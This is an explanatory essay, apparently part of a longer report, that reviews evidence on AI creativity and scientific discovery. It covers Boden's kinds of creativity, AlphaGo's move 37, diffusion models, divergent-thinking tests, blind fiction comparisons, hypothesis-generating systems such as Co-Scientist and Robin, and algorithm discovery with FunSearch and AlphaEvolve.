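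*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths projected from ECI scores with those reported for real work inside OpenAI and Google, including the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every four months, which is close to Todd's estimate.

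But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections. If that continues, real work will fall further behind, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Four months is a short period, though, and the projections are not direct measurements.

There is even less evidence about research itself. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed, and Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. Both results measure the models' ability at one time, not how quickly it was improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trial regularly with newer models.

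## Creativity compared with people

Creative work is an extreme case of open-ended work, because people disagree even about what counts as success. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) explain in *Creativity in AI* that the usual definition requires value as well as novelty, because a random process can produce original nonsense. Something has value if it works for its intended purpose, even a harmful one, so a person can be creative in designing instruments of torture. Boden added surprise as a third condition.

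Something can be new to its maker or new to the world. A schoolgirl who works out Pythagoras' theorem for herself is creative in the first sense but not the second. The first sense is hard to apply to a language model, since its training data may contain the theorem many times.

Some philosophers also say that creativity requires intention. Movements of the Earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes original, but people don't call the crust creative. By that standard, even a very good poem could not show that the machine that produced it was creative. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) treats whether computers could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. Comparisons of machines with people mostly avoid this question by judging only what each produces.

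### Boden's three kinds and move 37

Boden divides creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational kinds. They differ in how they affect the creator's conceptual space, which is the range of ideas open to the creator. The metaphor "time is a river" is combinational, and writing another fugue is exploratory. In transformational creativity, Boden writes in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), ideas "which previously were unthinkable now become possible". Arnold Schoenberg's decision to write music without a key is an example.

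The most famous candidate for machine creativity is a move in Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had long avoided such moves so early because they let the opponent secure too much territory along the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game.

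One of AlphaGo's networks had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose the move because it was also optimising to win. It searched through possible continuations, guided by a second network that had learned from games of self-play which positions tend to lead to a win.

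The move was new, surprising and valuable, so it meets the usual definition of creativity. It looks exploratory, because it was always legal and AlphaGo's search could always have reached it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory that built AlphaGo, made a similar distinction in 2018. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, he classed a chess move unlike any existing one as extrapolation and reserved the word "invention" for something like inventing chess.

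Move 37 was arguably transformational if the relevant conceptual space is the style of professional Go rather than the set of legal moves. It broke a convention of that style, and professionals have since adopted other moves that AlphaGo and its successors favoured. But in Boden's deepest cases, the creator thinks something they could not have thought before. AlphaGo had learned the convention only as a low probability for such moves, so it had no rule to overcome. Any conceptual space the move transformed was therefore that of the people watching.

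### How copying can produce something new

AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, which can lead to moves unlike those in human games. It is less obvious how a network trained only to reconstruct existing images accurately could make anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out an answer for small image generators in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

A diffusion model learns from images to which engineers have added random noise, in stages, until only static remains. The network learns to reverse the process, and generates an image by starting from fresh static and removing the noise step by step. A network that did this perfectly would proceed as follows:

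1. Calculate how probable it is that each training image was the origin of the noisy picture.
2. Move the picture towards every training image, in proportion to those probabilities.
3. Repeat at a slightly lower level of noise.

The probability of each training image is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the noisy picture and the training image (faded to match), and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose there are only two training images, and d² is 10 for a cat and 12 for a dog. When σ² is 1, the cat gets 73% of the probability. When σ² has fallen to 0.1, the same distances give it 99.995%. Each step towards the cat also makes the cat more probable, so the process ends with an exact copy of the training image. Any originality must therefore come from the network's failure to reach the optimum.

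Kamb and Ganguli identified two limits that make the network fail in a useful way. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Such a network looks locally, which means that it adjusts each pixel according to a small patch around it. It also treats positions alike, so it does not know where in the image a patch is, except near the edges. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best that a network could do under each limit:

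| Limits on the network | What it would generate |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Treats positions alike | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Looks locally | Mosaics of patches from different images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from anywhere in any image |

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A network without limits could generate only those two, but one limited to patches of 3×3 pixels can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, because six of the nine pixels in every patch match the middle one, but a single black dot on white is not. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

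To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained real networks on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They measured how the size of the patch shrank during generation and put those sizes into their formulas. They then started the formulas and the networks from the same static. The formulas predicted the individual images very well, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the pictures. They also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. By the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether part of the picture becomes a leg doesn't depend on how many legs there already are.

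This is combinational creativity, and the theory explains how the pictures come to be new, as a three-armed shirt is, better than it explains their value. Larger image generators also have attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. The network's pictures often looked like the predicted mosaics, but with part of the mosaic formed into a coherent object. The theory does not yet explain this coherence, and it does not cover language models.

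Image generators do not necessarily become less creative as they improve. The network that only copies is perfect on its training images, but it would do badly on any others. Doing well on unseen images requires a suitable inductive bias, and here that bias also produces the new images.

### Naming ten unrelated words

The largest comparisons between models and people use the Divergent Association Task, in which participants list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by how differently people use the words in a large body of text. By this measure, "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". The score is 100 × (1 − s), where s is the average similarity between pairs of words. Similarity usually ranges from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones.

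*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models, including GPT-4, beat the average person, but none reached the average of the more creative half of the people, let alone the top tenth. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes it choose improbable words more often, its average score of 85.6 was higher than 72% of the human scores. If scores follow a bell curve, that is still below the average of the top half, which is at about the 79th percentile.

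Other comparisons disagree about whether models or people are ahead. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions to differences in method. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found that models were no more creative on average than varied samples of people, and that people were ahead at the top end. The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of model. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. The 26,585 people in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) averaged 80.9, which would nearly close that gap.

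Zhuo and colleagues also tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion weights. On average, scores rose by about 1.5 points with each tenfold increase in size, which is less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people. The gains shrank as the models grew, both on this test and when the models wrote film plots, which the researchers scored in a similar way. Making models larger seems an inefficient way to raise these scores.

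Increasing these scores may not be worthwhile. Schapiro and colleagues report a score of 94.1, far above both people and models, for a simple program that picks words for their distance from one another and that nobody would call creative. A sceptic would also more or less expect a system trained on which words occur together to do well, so a high score is weak evidence for either side.

The test has only modest support even as a measure of human creativity. Its scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with those on another test, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Scores on that second test correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports of their creative achievements.

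For models, Schapiro and colleagues found that the word test predicted creative writing scores better than three other short tests, so it does measure something relevant. But Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) point out in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that it measures novelty but not value. When they also required the words to fit a given cue, advanced models tended to choose words that were more fitting but less novel, and smaller models often scored as the most creative.

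### Blind comparisons of fiction

Readers can judge value more directly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Judges then compared passages in pairs, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The judges were 28 people with the same kind of training as the graduates and 516 general readers with college degrees.

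The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. The published odds ratios imply that these readers chose the AI passage for its quality about a quarter of the time. General readers chose it about 57% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Trained readers now preferred its writing 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Both groups also thought it closer to the author's style. The model won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. Clichés partly explained trained readers' dislike of text that sounded like AI before fine-tuning, but not afterwards.

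The trained readers' verdict reversed after the models received a few hours of extra training on the right books, so the earlier result did not reflect a fixed limit on what such models can write. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may need less extra training.

The task limits what the result shows about creativity. The instructions specified the content in detail, the author being imitated had already invented the style, and a 450-word piece is too short to test plotting. At best, the result shows exploratory creativity in a space that somebody else created. The human writers faced the same restrictions and might have done better in their own voices.

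The result also depends on who is judging. Trained readers agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of the first set of passages, scoring 0.41 against 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Reader preference measures value to a particular audience, and a reader may well prefer the less original of two passages.

### The same river

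A good metaphor is less creative if a thousand writers all produce it. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers access to story ideas from AI. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges found those writers' stories more creative and better written than stories by people working alone, but that the stories were also more alike.

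Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect in the models' own writing. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used another network to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

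These numbers sound worse than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under one setting, which is two to three times the share for answers with different ideas, so an effect remains.

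A simpler count also shows the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried. Asking for startling imagery without clichés made the answers more varied but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Neither study shows that people would do better. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and many people would probably choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

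Asking one model the same question 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like asking 50 people. Repeated answers from one model are therefore poor evidence that it is less creative than a person. Similar answers from different models are better evidence, though models' training data overlaps much more than people's experience does.

The word test has a human comparison, and people's lists shared words far less often than GPT-4-turbo's did. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, over 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists included "ocean", while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Newer models also repeat words across lists. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model that Schapiro and colleagues tested, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

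The repetition probably comes from later training, which rewards good answers but not varied ones. Nakajima and colleagues also suspect that training and alignment make models' answers more appropriate and less creative. Prediction alone does not explain the repetition, because a model that predicted human lists perfectly would produce "car" at the human rate of 1.4% and be as varied as the people it learned from.

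Some kinds of progress may reduce variety. Schapiro and colleagues found that models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had a correlation of 0.87 with readers' votes on creative writing and −0.59 with the variety of a model's answers. More capable models seem to produce writing that people like better, but with less variety.

Patel and colleagues tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to see whether models are also becoming more alike. They asked each model for unusual uses of ten everyday objects and measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

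The researchers conclude that models are becoming less creative, which goes further than their measurements support, because two people may become more alike even as both become more inventive. They also compared whole lists of uses rather than individual ideas, so some of the convergence could reflect a shared way of laying out a list.

### Looking for a transformation

None of these measures could detect transformational creativity. The word test measures distances on a fixed map of existing meanings, and gives a profound connection the same score as a pointless one. In the fiction study, a passage in a radically new style would have lost marks for not resembling Han Kang's. Measures of variety would barely change in response to a radically new answer. If 49 answers compared time to a river and one changed how people write about time, it would affect only 4% of the pairs of answers.

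Most people would fail a test of transformational creativity too. It is so rare that an average over 100,000 people does not measure it, and a machine that never managed it could still match nearly everyone. Judges may also be slow to recognise it, as they were with Van Gogh. A blind test that takes an afternoon favours work that readers already know how to appreciate. Transformational creativity is easier to recognise in mathematics and science, because a new concept there can quickly let people prove or predict things they could not before.

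## Trials of machine-made hypotheses and research ideas

In the empirical sciences, an idea has to hold up in experiments, however much readers like it. Researchers have tested machine-made hypotheses on puzzles with known answers, with panels of experts and in living cells. The more realistic trials cost far more per hypothesis, so researchers run them on far fewer hypotheses.

### Explaining a set of clues

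The trials that are easiest to run test abduction, Peirce's term for proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gave four older models a rule and an observation and asked for the best explanation. For example, if everything that was in a bag is white and some balls are white, the balls may have come from the bag. In half of the 216 problems, the rule and observation led only to a consequence, not an explanation. If the observation is that the balls came from the bag, it follows that they are white, but their whiteness does not explain why they were in the bag. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 42%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options, and it was wrong on every problem that had no explanation. It seems to have confused what follows from a fact with what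 would explain it.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight newer language models on problems from 27 collections, including medical cases, detective stories and faults in computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, three versions of Gemma 4 (31B, E4B and E2B) and three of Qwen 3.5 (27B, 4B and 2B). Several are small enough to run on a personal computer, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

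Models were much worse at writing explanations than at choosing them from a list. On one dataset that allowed both, average accuracy was 38.2% for writing and 84.5% for choosing. On another, it was 47.5% and 82.8%. These scores are not quite comparable, because a model can choose correctly by luck, and because another language model marked the written explanations against a single reference answer and may have rejected good alternatives. Writing out the reasoning first helped when models had to chain facts together, but it often hurt when they had to come up with their own explanations.

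Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models revise their answers as they receive more evidence. In cases based on real cyberattacks, a model received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named the responsible group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. The published figures imply that about 326 runs began with a wrong answer, and only seven of those ended with a right one.

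A lack of knowledge would produce much the same result as a resistance to changing answers. A small model that knows little about a hacking group can't recognise it from further evidence. The smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never named the right group. The finding also comes from a single collection, and the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. It is good evidence that these models rarely revise a first guess when they answer quickly, but weak evidence about a model that reasons at length, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by experiment.

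In other tests, the models could choose what to ask, as a doctor does. Gemini 3.8 Flash's questions were relevant 52% of the time at the first step, but only 25% at the last step measured. Part of this fall is because difficult cases take longer and so make up more of the later steps.

### Ideas that experts rated

Unlike the answers to these puzzles, the quality of a research idea isn't known beforehand, so experimenters have to ask experts or carry the idea out.

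In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers who study how computers process language and gave each 10 days to write one idea. The competing system, which used the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up papers, generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people.

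The experts rated the machine's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the people's ideas 4.84, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random review of a machine's idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a person's idea about 62% of the time. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the machine's ideas and 4.68 for the people's.

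The 49 people may not have submitted their best ideas. Thirty-seven thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Generating more ideas soon stopped helping, since only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

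### Ideas that researchers carried out

A year later, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the machine's ideas and 19 of the people's. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the test data but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

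| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before and after | Machine's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on all four measures. This eliminated the machine's lead, but the trial did not establish that the people's ideas were better. The final differences are statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences was significant.

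A small part of the fall may be due to chance. The 24 machine ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average in the earlier study was about 5.5. Unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second rating, but this could explain only about half a point of a drop of nearly two points.

Some of the machine's proposals were also impractical. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements, which is a large assumption. After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method was expensive or hardly better than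 a simple alternative.

The experts had therefore overrated the machine's proposals much more than the people's. This may be because training on human preferences makes a model better at writing proposals that sound promising than at thinking of methods that work. Among the machine's ideas, those that seemed more exciting beforehand even tended to seem less exciting afterwards. This is a serious problem for any trial that relies only on expert opinion. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the ideas came from a 2024 model and all concerned ways of writing instructions for language models.

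### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Machines were testing their own hypotheses before large language models existed. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robotic system that generated hypotheses from a computer model of yeast, designed and ran experiments, and interpreted the results. Adam identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions. Its hypotheses came from a model that people had built, whereas newer systems start from the scientific literature.

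Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of its Gemini model, each with different instructions. According to Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, it works roughly as follows:

1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language.
2. One copy searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly through simulated debates.
3. Another copy reviews them and searches the web for evidence against them.
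4. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a rating.
5. A fourth refines the hypotheses, which then return to the tournament.
6. Human experts choose which hypotheses to test.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A hypothesis that is d points ahead of another should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system spent more time on them. But Gemini was the judge, so this shows only that Gemini preferred the later hypotheses.

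Such judges may be unreliable. In Si and colleagues' first study, the best language model agreed with the experts about good and bad ideas only 53% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. Those findings concern other models, but Gottweis and colleagues' own check, in which experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, was not very reassuring either. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5.

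### What Co-Scientist got right

Laboratory tests are more informative. Gottweis and colleagues first looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts picked five of the system's 30 best suggestions, and three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a trial with leukaemia patients. The system proposed using it earlier in treatment.

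The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while cells without leukaemia needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues call this margin promising. However, two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would have harmed the healthy cells first. The idea was also not entirely new. According to the system's own output, other researchers had already tried to treat this leukaemia by targeting the protein that KIRA6 blocks.

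In a separate test on liver scarring, two of three suggested treatments worked in miniature livers grown from human cells. Success rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen by experts alone, or at random, would work.

In the most interesting test, researchers in London gave Co-Scientist a short description of a puzzle whose answer they had found but not yet published. The puzzle was how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread to many species of bacteria. The DNA travels in a shell that can attach to tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced this explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

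This resembles the test of abduction proposed earlier, in which a model has to explain something whose explanation is not in its training data. But the same group had published a paper in 2023 about how this DNA takes tails from viruses, so the system only had to extend a known mechanism to more species. Its hypothesis was still correct and unpublished, but this is a single case, and the people who chose the question knew the answer.

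### Robin and the search for an eye treatment

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built a system called Robin that also analyses the results of experiments. Nature Asia reports that it uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both from 2025. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin then went through these steps:

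1. It reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten possible causes of the disease, with a laboratory test for each.
2. A language model compared the suggestions in pairs. The winner was to help cells at the back of the eye swallow waste, which they do less well in people with the disease.
3. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 drugs that might help.
4. People tested the top five, and Robin analysed the data. A drug called Y-27632 worked.
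5. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected. One that helps cells to pump out fats had become three times as active.
6. Robin suggested more drugs. People tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which Japan already allows as a treatment for glaucoma.

Much of this was already in the literature. One of the papers Robin found had shown that Y-27632 helps such cells swallow waste. Ripasudil acts on the same protein, and other researchers had proposed drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had also searched for compounds that increase this swallowing. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the result as combining existing insights, and claim only that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of this effect.

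Robin's analysis of the data was less reliable than its choice of drug. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Such analyses depend on which cells are counted. A later account gives the automatic figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human one. Both analyses indicate that the drug works in a dish, but nobody yet knows whether it helps patients.

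*Nature* published the work on both systems in May 2026. That month, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) added in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the team had confirmed Robin's results in human retinal cells. They also reported a more original hypothesis, that an experimental drug called KL001 could help the cells swallow waste by changing their daily rhythm. As far as they know, nobody had proposed this mechanism before.

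Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both papers as "largely straightforward", in the form "this drug will work for that". That seems fair for most of them. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's creators said ripasudil was not yet a "move-37" moment. But proposing new uses for existing drugs is ordinary scientific work, and doing it well requires selecting plausible hypotheses from thousands of possible ones. The results are hard to reconcile with Larson's view that machines that learn from data can't do abduction at all, though they fit better with the weaker view that such machines mostly recombine explanations people have already written down.

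### Predicting a protein's shape

AlphaFold, AI's best-known contribution to biology, predicts the shapes of proteins and does not propose hypotheses of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that scientists had measured, to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. By 2020, its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

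AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but offers no theory of how the chain folds or why it ends up that way. In this respect it is like the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, although it is far more useful. Each prediction is a hypothesis about one protein that scientists can test. But people had decided what form the answer should take and had measured the examples. This fits Darwiche's view that fitted functions could do a great deal without understanding anything. AlphaFold's success is therefore strong evidence that prediction can advance science, but weak evidence that a predictor will form explanations.

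### Forecasting discoveries

The bacterial test worked because the answer was unpublished. A more systematic version would train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for later discoveries. This is difficult to do well because there is much less text from earlier periods, a single wrongly dated document can reveal the answer, and whoever writes the question already knows the answer and may hint at it.

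Researchers can run a rougher version of this test with ordinary models, since their training data also ends at some date. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They tested six models on advances from after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 did best at choosing the method behind an advance from four options, and was right 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, its answers averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. Models do much better when they can see the right answer in a list, as in *AbductionBench*. But a proposed method that differs from the scientists' might also have worked.

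All six models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when asked whether a particular advance would happen. The questions may be at fault, rather than the models' foresight. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future explains little of its failure. Some questions were also extremely specific. In one, GPT-5.4 had to say whether a method would show that a certain kind of drug strengthens painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. It wrongly answered no because such a narrow result seemed unlikely.

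The models' predicted dates also tended to be too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for GPT-4o. Guessing the average date of the advances every time gave better results than any model, though a forecaster could not have known that average beforehand.

People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison on 100 advances in AI. Given the same background information, they correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. This doesn't show that current models are worse than people at the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and on the full set of advances it chose the right method only 53% of the time, far less often than GPT-5.4. The people also took part after many of the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised,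 but some may have half-remembered the answer.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI can generate hypotheses faster than people can test them. In Google's leukaemia trial, experts chose only five of Co-Scientist's 30 best suggestions to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind (2026) has since made the system available to individual researchers, so the backlog of untested hypotheses will probably grow.

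A growing backlog is not evidence that the hypotheses are good. It would grow if AI supplied many promising ideas, but also if it supplied many poor ones that sounded promising. Poor hypotheses do more than waste time. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses with an experiment that confirms 80% of true ones and, by mistake, 5% of false ones:

| True hypotheses among the 1,000 | True ones confirmed | False ones confirmed | Share of confirmed hypotheses that are true |
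|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

If the extra hypotheses are worse on average, a positive result becomes less trustworthy even though the experiment has not changed.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, and some of them have built such a system. They think AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the ideas already implicit in what people know, and that most research papers do the same. They expect people to remain responsible for asking new kinds of question. But they worry that plausible papers will appear faster than anyone can check them, and that scientists who consult the same models will converge on the same methods. The near-duplicates among Claude's 4,000 ideas suggest that the second worry is reasonable.

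Having many hypotheses is most useful when someone can pick out the good ones without much work, and the trials so far give little reason to think that experts or language models can do this from a written proposal. The reliable method is to carry out the ideas, but at about 100 hours each, one researcher would need about ten years to test the 200 distinct ideas that Claude produced on a single topic.

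## The record of discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

AI systems have made their most important discoveries so far in mathematics and in the design of algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. In these fields, a computer can check whether an idea works, for example by testing whether a program sorts a list correctly or whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. Testing ideas this way takes much less time and effort, so AI systems can try a great many and keep only those that work.

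### Proposing, scoring and trying again

One method joins prediction to optimisation:

1. People write a checker that gives any proposed program a score, and supply a simple program to start from.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new versions.
3. The checker runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The best ones become the examples for the next round.

Random changes to a program nearly always break it. A model trained to predict code makes changes that at least look sensible, so far more of them work. The method works even if most of the changes are wrong, because the checker discards the failures.

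Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method in 2023 on a puzzle that resembles the card game Set. Each card is a list of eight entries, and each entry is 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 possible cards. The aim is to collect as many cards as possible without including any three whose entries in each position are either all the same or all different. The largest previously known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote a short function that gave each card a priority, and a fixed program then added cards in that order whenever the rule allowed. People could read the winning functions, and on a related problem they noticed a symmetry in one that helped them search further.

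AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, rewrites whole programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works even when the entries are complex numbers.

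A saving of one multiplication in 49 is only 2%, but it grows when the method is used on blocks within blocks:

| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Multiplications for 1,024×1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen | 49 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 255 million |

For the larger matrices, the saving over Strassen's method is about 10%. (This does not make a real computer 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time.)

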